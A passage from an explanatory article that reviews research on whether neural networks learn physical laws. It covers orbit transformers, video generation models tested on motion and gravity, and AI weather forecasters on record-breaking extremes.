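where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly at large D.

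Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues suggested that this was probably because small errors build up when a network's predictions become its next inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network had to learn to correct for errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

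The resulting network could use up to 100 past positions. Linear probes on its internal values recovered the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. Liu and colleagues then cut the context to the last two positions. This is enough for Newton's method if the strength of the star's pull is known, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

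A planet moves in a circular orbit at distance 1 from a star at the origin, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is 1. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199) over the next step. Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

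With this short context, force became the quantity that the probes recovered best:

| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Their three changes (continuous coordinates, noise and a short context) are inductive biases. None of them contains the law of gravity, but the short context does reflect the knowledge that two positions are enough to predict the next one.

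The Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, predicted familiar orbits better than the other network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater robustness to noise, since it uses many positions rather than two. A developer who chose between the networks by their error on held-out orbits would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism should do better in radically new situations. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu adds that fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, to which Newton's laws still apply.

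The two-position network might not do better in every new situation. In its training data GM was always 1, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a network can encode that force perfectly without representing mass. If the star were twice as heavy, the two-position network would receive no information about the change and would probably predict that the planet's path bends only half as much as it should. This is the same problem as predicting a throw on the Moon from speed alone. The Keplerian network might predict these orbits better, because planets around a heavier star still follow ellipses and 100 positions show how fast they move.

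Vafa and colleagues used solar systems whose stars had many different masses. Two positions would not have been enough to predict even familiar orbits in these systems, because a third is needed to work out the acceleration.

### Was the force there before fine-tuning?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning in the force test damaged the knowledge the test was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment with a 109-million-weight orbit network, but kept its weights fixed and trained only a linear probe to read out the force. On 50 out-of-distribution test sets, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier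 to read out.

Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data were too narrow, since every star in their copy had the same mass. Fine-tuning on these data weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, both needed for the inverse-square law. This explanation fits the test on our solar system better than the test on simulated systems, for which Vafa and colleagues say they sampled stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

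These results can be consistent with the poor map of space that Liu and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues examined how the network represents the bins at its input, while Internò and colleagues could read the force best at a deep layer. Later layers may have partly compensated for the poor map.

Reading a force from the network with a probe does not show that the network learned a law. The probe's average error was about 25 per cent, and the formula recovered from it was 1/r² plus an unexplained function of distance and the star's mass. Vafa and colleagues also point out that many quantities may be readable from a network's internal values, and that a probe can't show which of them the network uses. It seems likely that the orbit network held approximate information about force but that fine-tuning did not use it. The information would then be of little help to someone who wants to adapt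 such a network by fine-tuning.

### Later tests outside the familiar range

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned similar orbit transformers to predict forces. Each network was trained on the orbits of eight planets, with 25 known forces per orbit, then tested on changed orbits without further training. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

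| Network | Original orbits | More elongated orbits | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Best variant | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The best variant used positions relative to the star and was also trained on how each body moves from one moment to the next. Even so, the cosine between its predicted force and the true force was 0.54, which corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. Direction should be the easy part of the law, since the force always points at the star, whatever the masses are.

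Christou and colleagues also compared how well several variants forecast positions. The variant with the lowest error on ordinary orbits was not the best on very elongated orbits or on longer forecasts. This supports the worry about choosing a model by its score on familiar data. But none of the variants had a two-position context, so Liu and colleagues' prediction about force-based networks remains open.

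A different system gives more encouraging evidence for networks with short contexts. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained small transformers on the logistic map, a rule that turns each number x in a sequence into the next one:

next x = r x(1 − x)

For r between 1 and 3, the sequence settles on a single number. At r = 3.2 it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. As r increases further, the length of the repeating cycle doubles again and again, and then the sequence becomes chaotic.

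The transformers trained only on values of r from 2 to 3, so their training data contained no lasting cycles. Given just r and the current x, they still reproduced the doublings, up to a cycle of 128 numbers, and then the chaos. Each doubling comes after a smaller increase in r than the last. The ratio of each increase to the next approaches 4.6692, and one transformer's sequences gave 4.6687.

The network did extrapolate, but under favourable conditions. It received r as an input, and its training sequences started from values of x across the whole range from 0 to 1. For any given x, the next value is also proportional to r, and Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate linear relations like this most easily. The force on a planet, by contrast, is not a linear function of distance. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* also cites experiments in which other transformers failed to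 predict a system's collapse when their training data contained no such collapse.

### Stable scores without a rule

A model can also score as well in a new setting without having learned any rule. Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, simulated groups of 12 tiny magnets in which some pairs were linked and influenced each other. The networks were given the magnetisation over time and had to identify which of the 66 possible pairs were linked. In the main experiment 25 pairs were linked, so a model that always answered "no links" would be right about 41 of the 66 pairs, or 62.1 per cent.

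All training data came from temperature 1. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.05, a transformer's accuracy fell from about 90 to 75 per cent, while that of a three-layer convolutional network, which combines neighbouring values, stayed near 63 per cent. The transformer still identified far more of the 25 real links, so the change in accuracy alone is a misleading measure of robustness here. The convolutional network predicted only about three links on average. A model that predicts three links scores between 57.6 and 66.7 per cent whichever three it picks, and a score of 63 per cent means that about two of them were real.

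On groups with unfamiliar patterns of links, every network scored below the 62.1 per cent that a model would get by naming no links. Every network also scored below that level at high temperatures, but those low scores are weak evidence about whether a network has learned a rule, because heat obscures the influence of the links.

Success at a task can be similarly misleading. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that control simple simulated machines and contain a component trained to predict the results of their actions. Some agents earned high rewards although this component's predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the prediction component alone. On two tasks with camera images as input, the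 rewards dropped sharply because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model of the machine.

A more direct test for a rule is to change one physical quantity and check whether the output changes as the law requires. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) did this for a transformer that predicts a radar signal from recordings of a walking person. By the Doppler law, the signal's frequency is 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. The training data contained neither v nor the frequency as a separate quantity. The researchers multiplied v by various factors without changing the sideways motion. If the network follows the law, the average predicted frequency should be multiplied by the same factor.

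Their score for agreement with the law was 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The test covered speeds up to 2.6 m/s, the most the radar can resolve and slightly above the training maximum of 2.24 m/s. A network that ignored speed, as the convolutional network ignored most links, would have failed it. When they altered only the sideways motion, the prediction barely changed, as the law requires.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the agreement. They ran the network on the original and the altered motion, then copied the internal values of selected components from the second run into the first. Copying the values of 9 of the 18 components recovered 91 per cent of the score.

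Above 2.6 m/s, the network's predictions no longer followed the law closely. The training data contained no such speeds, and the radar could not have measured them correctly, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Chen and colleagues tested only one linear law and changed the speed of the whole body by the same factor. The method also requires knowing the law beforehand.

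## Do video models learn how objects move, or copy the nearest example?

A model that has learned how objects move should be able to continue a video of a ball moving faster than any in its training data. This is hard to test with ordinary footage, because nobody knows every speed it contains. Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on simulated balls, so they knew which speeds and sizes were new.

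The simulated videos showed three kinds of motion in two dimensions: a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball launched sideways and falling under constant gravity. The world was 10 units wide. In the training videos, balls had speeds from 1 to 4 units per second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units. The out-of-distribution tests used slower balls (0 to 0.8 units per second), faster balls (4.5 to 6), or balls smaller or larger than those in training.

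The models were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clear video remains. Each video had 32 frames. A model received the first three, which are enough to work out the ball's velocity, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the average difference between the ball's velocity in the generated video and its true velocity.

For motion at constant speed, the smallest model (22 million weights), trained on 30,000 videos, had an error of 0.022 on familiar speeds and sizes. The 310-million-weight model, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, which is almost perfect because the measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on correct videos. But on unfamiliar speeds and sizes, the same model had an error of 0.427.

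More data and larger models did not reliably reduce the out-of-distribution error. A model with 90 million weights had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Kang and colleagues also trained a 456-million-weight model on the largest set, and it did no better.

The law here is just that the ball's velocity stays constant. Its later speed is therefore a linear function of its earlier speed, the kind of relation that Xu and colleagues found networks extrapolate most easily. But these models worked with compressed pictures, and a pixel's brightness is not a linear function of the ball's speed.

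The evidence that the models copied their training videos comes from other experiments, not from the error of 0.427. If the test speeds were evenly spread, always returning the nearest training speed would give an average error of 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones. The figure of 0.427 also includes balls of unfamiliar size moving at familiar speeds.

### Missing speeds and reversing balls

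In one experiment, the training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. When the first three frames showed a ball moving at an intermediate speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until its motion resembled the training videos. With a narrower gap, the model kept most balls at the right speed. It also improved when the researchers put back some speeds from inside the gap, without increasing the total number of videos.

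For collisions, Kang and colleagues left square regions of the two balls' starting speeds out of the training data. When training data surrounded a missing region, the error there stayed close to the in-distribution error, even when the region was large. Errors were large outside the convex hull of the training speeds. The hull was useful for predicting error here because its dimensions were two known physical factors.

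Being inside the hull did not always make predictions accurate, though. The constant-speed model got speeds such as 2.5 wrong, even though 2.5 lies midway between 1.25 and 3.75. This may be because its training data left out those speeds altogether, whereas the collision holes only left out some pairings of the two balls' speeds, and each speed had still occurred in training.

Models trained on balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 made strange errors when tested on slower balls. If all the training balls moved from left to right, the model made the slow balls move too fast. If the training set also contained mirrored videos, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a mirrored training video.

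Copying the training example with the closest velocity would not produce this error, because a ball moving right at 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the model did copy a training example, it must have used a looser measure of similarity, perhaps because a slow ball hardly moves in three frames.

To find out what the models treated as similar, the researchers tested features in pairs. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square straight after the given frames, and a red square likewise turned into a red ball. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Across the other pairings, the models were most likely to keep colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

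Colour also affected speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, a model made slow blue balls move much too fast. A control model trained only on red balls did not make this error.

Kang and colleagues think the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Changing a ball's colour alters almost every pixel in it, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. They tested this with red rings and blue balls, because turning a ring into a ball also requires filling the hole. The model no longer always preserved colour, and could turn a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring. The order therefore seems to depend on what the objects look like, and may differ for other objects.

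The order was also weaker when size and speed varied continuously instead of taking two extreme values. In most test videos, objects then kept both the right size and speed, although those combinations were missing from training. So copying doesn't explain everything the models did.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The same study found much better results for new combinations in more complex scenes. Objects fell and collided in each scene, which contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars, jars and fixed balls. Of the 70 possible combinations of four types, Kang and colleagues kept ten for testing and trained the 456-million-weight model on some or all of the rest. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

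| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Even the set of six combinations included every pair of object types, but that was not enough for the model to produce plausible scenes with four types. The model also needed to be large, as one with 90 million weights, trained on all 60 combinations, produced implausible videos 24 per cent of the time.

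Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos. Their experiment increased both together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. However, the model trained on six combinations already did well on those six, which suggests that too little variety limited it more than too few examples.

In simpler scenes, the models could sometimes combine movements they had only seen separately. One training set contained videos of a moving blue square beside a still red ball, and videos of a red ball bouncing off a wall beside a still square. The model correctly generated a video in which both moved. In another experiment, none of the training videos of objects bouncing off a wall included a red ball. When the model had to combine a collision with a bounce, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

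The 10 per cent figure comes from people judging on first impression, who miss small mistakes, so it cannot be compared with the velocity errors. Some generated videos looked plausible but differed from the simulation.

These were also small models, trained on plain shapes with one value of gravity. The study shows that more data of the same narrow kind does not produce a general law of motion. It is weaker evidence about models with billions of weights that learn from natural video. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one such pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, on the constant-speed videos. Its error was 0.05 in-distribution and 0.91 out-of-distribution, both higher than the errors of their own 90-million-weight model. But fine-tuning on narrow data can damage what a network has already learned, as Internò and colleagues argued about the orbit network.

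### Telling possible videos from impossible ones

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of which is impossible. If babies look longer at a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, they probably expected it to reappear. In a violation-of-expectation test for networks, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The network passes if its error is larger for the impossible video, so random guessing would pass about 50 per cent of the time.

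*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Its encoder turns a video into numbers that describe the content, and another part predicts these numbers, rather than pixels, for the hidden regions. In the test, V-JEPA predicted the numbers for the next frames, and the researchers measured how far its predictions were from the encoder's numbers for the actual frames.

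V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which has real filmed scenes. Untrained networks scored close to 50 per cent. A network that predicts pixels (VideoMAEv2) and two language models that accept video (Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did only slightly better than untrained networks. For every method, the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best score on each property, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

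A version of the model trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. The kind of video mattered more than the amount, since a version trained only on short clips of hand movements and similar actions scored close to chance.

V-JEPA was good at detecting when an object vanished or changed shape. It was no better than an untrained network at detecting impossible collisions or objects that passed through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. On tests of gravity, a smaller version scored 75 per cent on GRASP, compared with 55 per cent for untrained networks, but was not significantly better than them on InfLevel.

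The plain scenes in IntPhys may account for part of the 98 per cent. *IntPhys 2* (2025) instead uses photorealistic scenes with complex lighting, objects hidden behind others and, in some cases, a moving camera.

V-JEPA's results show that a network can learn from natural video that objects persist, then apply this in artificial scenes that look very different. But natural video is full of objects that persist, so only the scenes' appearance was new. The tests also don't require exact predictions of motion, so a network that predicted every ball would fall as slowly as on the Moon could still detect that a ball hanging in mid-air was wrong.

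### Continuing a real experiment

A continuation test is more demanding, because the model has to generate what happens next. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced the best-known one, Physics-IQ, which covers 66 real experiments with solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from each of three angles, in eight-second videos. A model receives a description of the experiment and either the first three seconds, if it accepts video, or the frame at the three-second mark. It then generates the remaining five seconds.

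Three of the four measures compare where movement occurs in the generated and real videos. The simplest calculates their overlap by dividing the area where both videos show movement by the area where at least one does. Two real takes of the same experiment never match perfectly, so the benchmark scores the model relative to the match between them. If the takes have an overlap of 0.8 and the generated video has an overlap of 0.4 with the real one, the model scores 50% on this measure. The other measures also cover when movement occurs, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match.

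The original study found that a model's visual realism was largely unrelated to its physical accuracy. A later audit of the benchmark, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), found that 69 of the 198 test prompts were unclear and that 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving its speed. In one generated video the ball stopped, but a model could not have worked out the correct speed from knowledge of physics alone.

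When Rädsch and colleagues corrected the benchmark's prompts and videos and changed its scoring, the ranking of six models changed. Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, fell from first place to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Small score differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence about which model has learned more physics.

### Measuring the physics directly

A benchmark can check a generated video without comparing it to a particular recording, by measuring a relation that every correct video must satisfy. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees over level ground rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity. Only the ratio matters, so a tester can measure both distances in pixels without knowing the scale of the picture.

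Gao, Liu and colleagues built 40 tests of this kind and ran eight video models on them (*World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, 2026). A separate model first gives each video a consistency score, which is low if objects vanish or the required event cannot be seen. Consistency counts for 15 per cent of the total and the physical measurements for 85 per cent. A video with a consistency score below 80 gets no credit for the physical measurements. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

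| Model | All 40 tests | Free fall | Throw at 45° | Water level in connected vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 98.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 97.7 |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion weights) | 35.7 | 22.7 | 10.4 | 93.1 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 |

The measuring program gave an average physical score of 97.5 to animations that followed the laws exactly, so measurement error explains little of the gap. The models did best where the correct result is a stable arrangement, such as equal water levels. They did worst on events with several stages, and every model got zero for physics when a block of ice containing a stone melted.

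Free fall is the clearest case. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average total was 26.6. Between 12 and 15 of those points came from consistency, so the average physical score was between 14 and 17 out of 100. The physical test checks whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. A ball accelerating steadily under the Moon's gravity would pass, so the models' problem was not just a wrong value of g.

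Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, also measured effective gravity. They gave several models, including Google's Veo 3, a picture of a ball at a known height h and timed its fall in the generated video. They calculated effective gravity as 2h/t², where t is the time the ball took to land. The models' averages ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth. At 1.81 m/s², the average for a smaller version of Wan, a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall 2 metres, compared with 0.64 seconds on Earth.

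The models might have been producing slow-motion video, which is common in real footage. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested this by speeding up each model's videos by a constant factor. This brought the average gravitational acceleration closer to 9.81 m/s² for many models, but individual videos still varied widely.

They also dropped two balls from different heights in the same video. The times should satisfy

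t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

so a ball dropped from 4 m should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 m, whatever the playback speed or the strength of gravity. Most models failed this test. In videos from Veo 3 and the larger version of Wan, the higher ball fell much less far than the lower one in the same time.

### Asking for a different gravity

According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the hardest test of a model's physical grounding is to change one physical quantity and check that only the right part of the video changes. For example, a ball released in the same way under two strengths of gravity should follow two different paths in front of the same background. *CRONOS* (2026) also tests whether the motion stays the same when only the camera angle or an object's appearance changes. Kang and colleagues' models would have failed a test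 like that, because a ball's colour changed its speed.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on household scenes in which objects slide, fall and knock each other over. The prompts specified friction, starting speeds and gravity, which ranged from 1.62 m/s² (the Moon's) to 24 m/s². To find the gravity in a generated video, the researchers reran the scene in a simulator with many values and picked the one that best matched the video's motion.

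This only works if the other quantities are fixed. A book sliding to a halt on a table decelerates at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration, so its motion can be used to calculate the product of the two but not either one alone. The researchers therefore set friction to the value in the prompt when they estimated gravity.

The method recovered gravity to within 3.6 per cent from correct videos. The best of the ten models, MiniMax-H3, had a typical error of 73.5 per cent. The gravity in the generated videos hardly depended on the gravity in the prompt, with rank correlations from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When prompted for the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3 once generated motion that matched 11.8 m/s², which is closer to the Earth's.

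Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can on the table, while a faster one tips it onto a shelf. A model that always produces the same outcome gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets 25 per cent. The best score was 42.1 per cent, but the prompts sometimes described the outcome. Without such descriptions, no model exceeded 12 per cent, so the models probably produced the same outcome for both scenes in most pairs.

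Networks that analyse video instead of generating it also have trouble with unfamiliar gravity. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 vision-language models (language models that accept pictures) with multiple-choice questions about simulated objects moving in reconstructions of real places. Most of the models plotted got 25 to 35 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The models did about as well as usual when asked what would happen if an object were moved or resized, but worse when asked about much weaker gravity.

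Some of the answers did not depend on the pictures. When the object in question was hidden, 12 of the 31 models tested this way improved. A model can often estimate the mass of a board game from its name.

Cavada and colleagues also trained small add-on networks to read the force of gravity on each object from the internal values of ten vision networks. The training videos all had Earth's gravity, while gravity in the test videos ranged from 0.98 to 20 m/s². The add-ons still found the right direction, but their errors in strength rose sharply (from 14.9 to 33.3 for the vision network DINO). We can't conclude much about the vision networks from this, because with only one value of gravity in training, an add-on could do well by treating it as a constant, just as v²/9.81 fits every throw on Earth.

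### Does a realistic video show knowledge of the law?

Some people argue that video models learn how objects move, because the simplest way to predict millions of videos well is to learn the physical laws behind them. OpenAI made a similar claim when it described scaling up video models as a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *PhysWeep* that a video can look natural while showing the wrong value of a physical quantity. Viewers rarely know the exact height of a falling object or the playback speed, so they can't tell that gravity is wrong by a factor of five. Viewers also disagree with one another. When Gao and colleagues had people rate videos for physical correctness, two people's ratings put a pair of videos in the same order only 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as a possible answer.

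Automatic measures of visual similarity can be a poor test of whether a model predicts motion correctly. In the PhysResponse tests, a "video" that repeated the first frame throughout matched the correct video more closely, on three standard measures, than any of the ten models' outputs did. Most of each picture is background, so leaving everything still lowers the score only a little, and moving an object to the wrong place may lower it more.

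The models may have failed the tests with altered gravity because they didn't understand the prompt. Captions on ordinary videos rarely give gravity in metres per second squared, so a model could know how objects fall on Earth without having learned what "1.62 m/s²" means. The tests with ordinary gravity are stronger evidence, because real footage contains many falling objects and the models still got both the rate of fall and the relation between height and time wrong. Current video models seem to have learned what a fall looks like, but not the law precisely enough to predict how an object will fall.

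Some of these errors may be easy to correct. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for Wan on just 100 clips of single falling balls. Average gravity in the model's videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², and the improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to balls on slopes, which the clips did not include. They take this to mean that the model had already learned some physics that it was not using. But the add-on may have done little more than make things fall faster, since individual videos still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s².

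Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same family of models on simulated videos with many values of gravity, friction and speed, and fed the numbers in the prompt to the models through a separate input. On four types of interaction missing from this training, the typical error in gravity fell from 140 per cent to between 40 and 69 per cent, and the error in starting speed fell from 93 per cent to between 13 and 16 per cent. These interactions were new combinations of familiar elements, with no new objects and no values outside the training range. Kang and colleagues had also found that more varied training helps with such combinations. Testing extrapolation would require a value outside the training range, such as gravity of 40 m/s².

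## Do models trained on weather records and molecular structures hold up beyond them?

Unlike most video models, weather models and molecular models learn from measured quantities, and known physics provides an independent check on their predictions.

When one of these models fails on an extreme case, it may lack a physical rule, or its training data may contain too few such cases. Adding examples doesn't show which explanation is right. For example, if a model predicts a throw's distance by copying the most similar throw in its training data, adding throws at 10 m/s would correct its error at that speed without teaching it the range formula, v²/g. Checking whether the model follows the rule in familiar cases is more informative, as is supplying the rule without new examples and seeing whether the error shrinks.

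### Learning from past weather

Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations of air motion step by step, while learned forecasters are neural networks fitted to past weather. Their training data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It covers the globe with about a million grid points, up to 28 km apart.

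FourCastNet, an early learned forecaster, takes 20 atmospheric variables across this grid and predicts their values six hours later. A five-day forecast requires 20 such steps, each starting from the previous output. The training data cover 1979 to 2015 and contain only about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots, so they may not include an event that happens once a century.

### Removing the strongest storms

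Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. They removed from the training data every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which excluded nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

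| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the snapshots, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms, also a quarter of the snapshots | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

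When the researchers started the third version from a storm that was already strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in its training data. All versions did about equally well on ordinary weather, so the usual scores did not reveal this failure.

The third version's training data still contained low pressures, because it included many strong storms from outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy in a different way from tropical cyclones and have different wind patterns. Low pressures and tropical cyclones had both occurred in training but never together, as with the fast red ball.

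Storms from another ocean basin were more useful. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there, even though its inputs implicitly reveal location.

To check for a missing rule, Sun and colleagues examined the balance of forces in the forecast storms. Away from the surface, the wind circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

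g × slope = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of constant air pressure rises away from the centre. At 50 km from the centre and 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 25 m/s requires a slope of 1.4 m per kilometre, and a wind of 50 m/s requires 5.4 m per kilometre.

Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts from the full version and from the version trained without strong storms both failed to satisfy it, by similar amounts. Sun and colleagues conclude that the second version failed mainly because it lacked examples. That seems right, but the full version forecast strong storms without satisfying the balance, so it probably relied on their resemblance to storms in its training data. A network that had learned the balance might have needed fewer examples,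 but the experiment didn't include one.

The experiment involved training 25 networks, each for about a week on four graphics processors. Because repeating it would take so much computing, researchers have mostly tested newer models on weather that broke local records.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025). They looked for land grid points where the weather in 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. One heatwave can produce many of these cases, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

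Three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) mostly did better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, across all weather conditions. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

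However, errors can grow in this way even when a model's forecasts have no cap. These models give a single forecast, and training them for low squared error makes them predict the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve around 40 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The best single forecast is 40 °C. If tomorrow turns out hotter than 41 °C, this forecast will be 1.5 degrees too low on average, and if it turns out hotter than 42 °C, 2.4 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues argue in *Beyond the record* (2026) that the growing errors therefore do not establish a structural limit.

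But averaging doesn't explain why HRES came closer. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, its squared error would be larger on average, even on the hottest days. The choice of reference data explains part of its lead. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against ERA5, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold, but HRES did better against the operational analysis. On record wind, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the evidence that the learned models have a real weakness is stronger for wind.

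Errors on heatwaves from the training years are also evidence against a simple cap on the temperatures these models can predict. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) compared forecasts of several heatwaves and found that those from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather could be too cold in training years as well as test years. A failure to extrapolate can't explain an error on an event that was in the training data.

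### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts break the record, the estimated chance of a record is 20 per cent. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble. The figures for the learned ensembles were 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast.

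A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's miss rate to between 9 and 16 per cent, so most of its misses came from forecasts that were too cool or too similar to one another. But the learned models still scored better than ECMWF on measures that also penalise false alarms. At 5,778 weather stations, they missed 50 to 52 per cent of records, against 62 to 63 per cent for the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble.

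Station data are useful here because the record cases in the ERA5 reanalysis often differ from those in the operational analysis. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles further beyond the record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each place's yearly maximum for the month. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble at the record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it.

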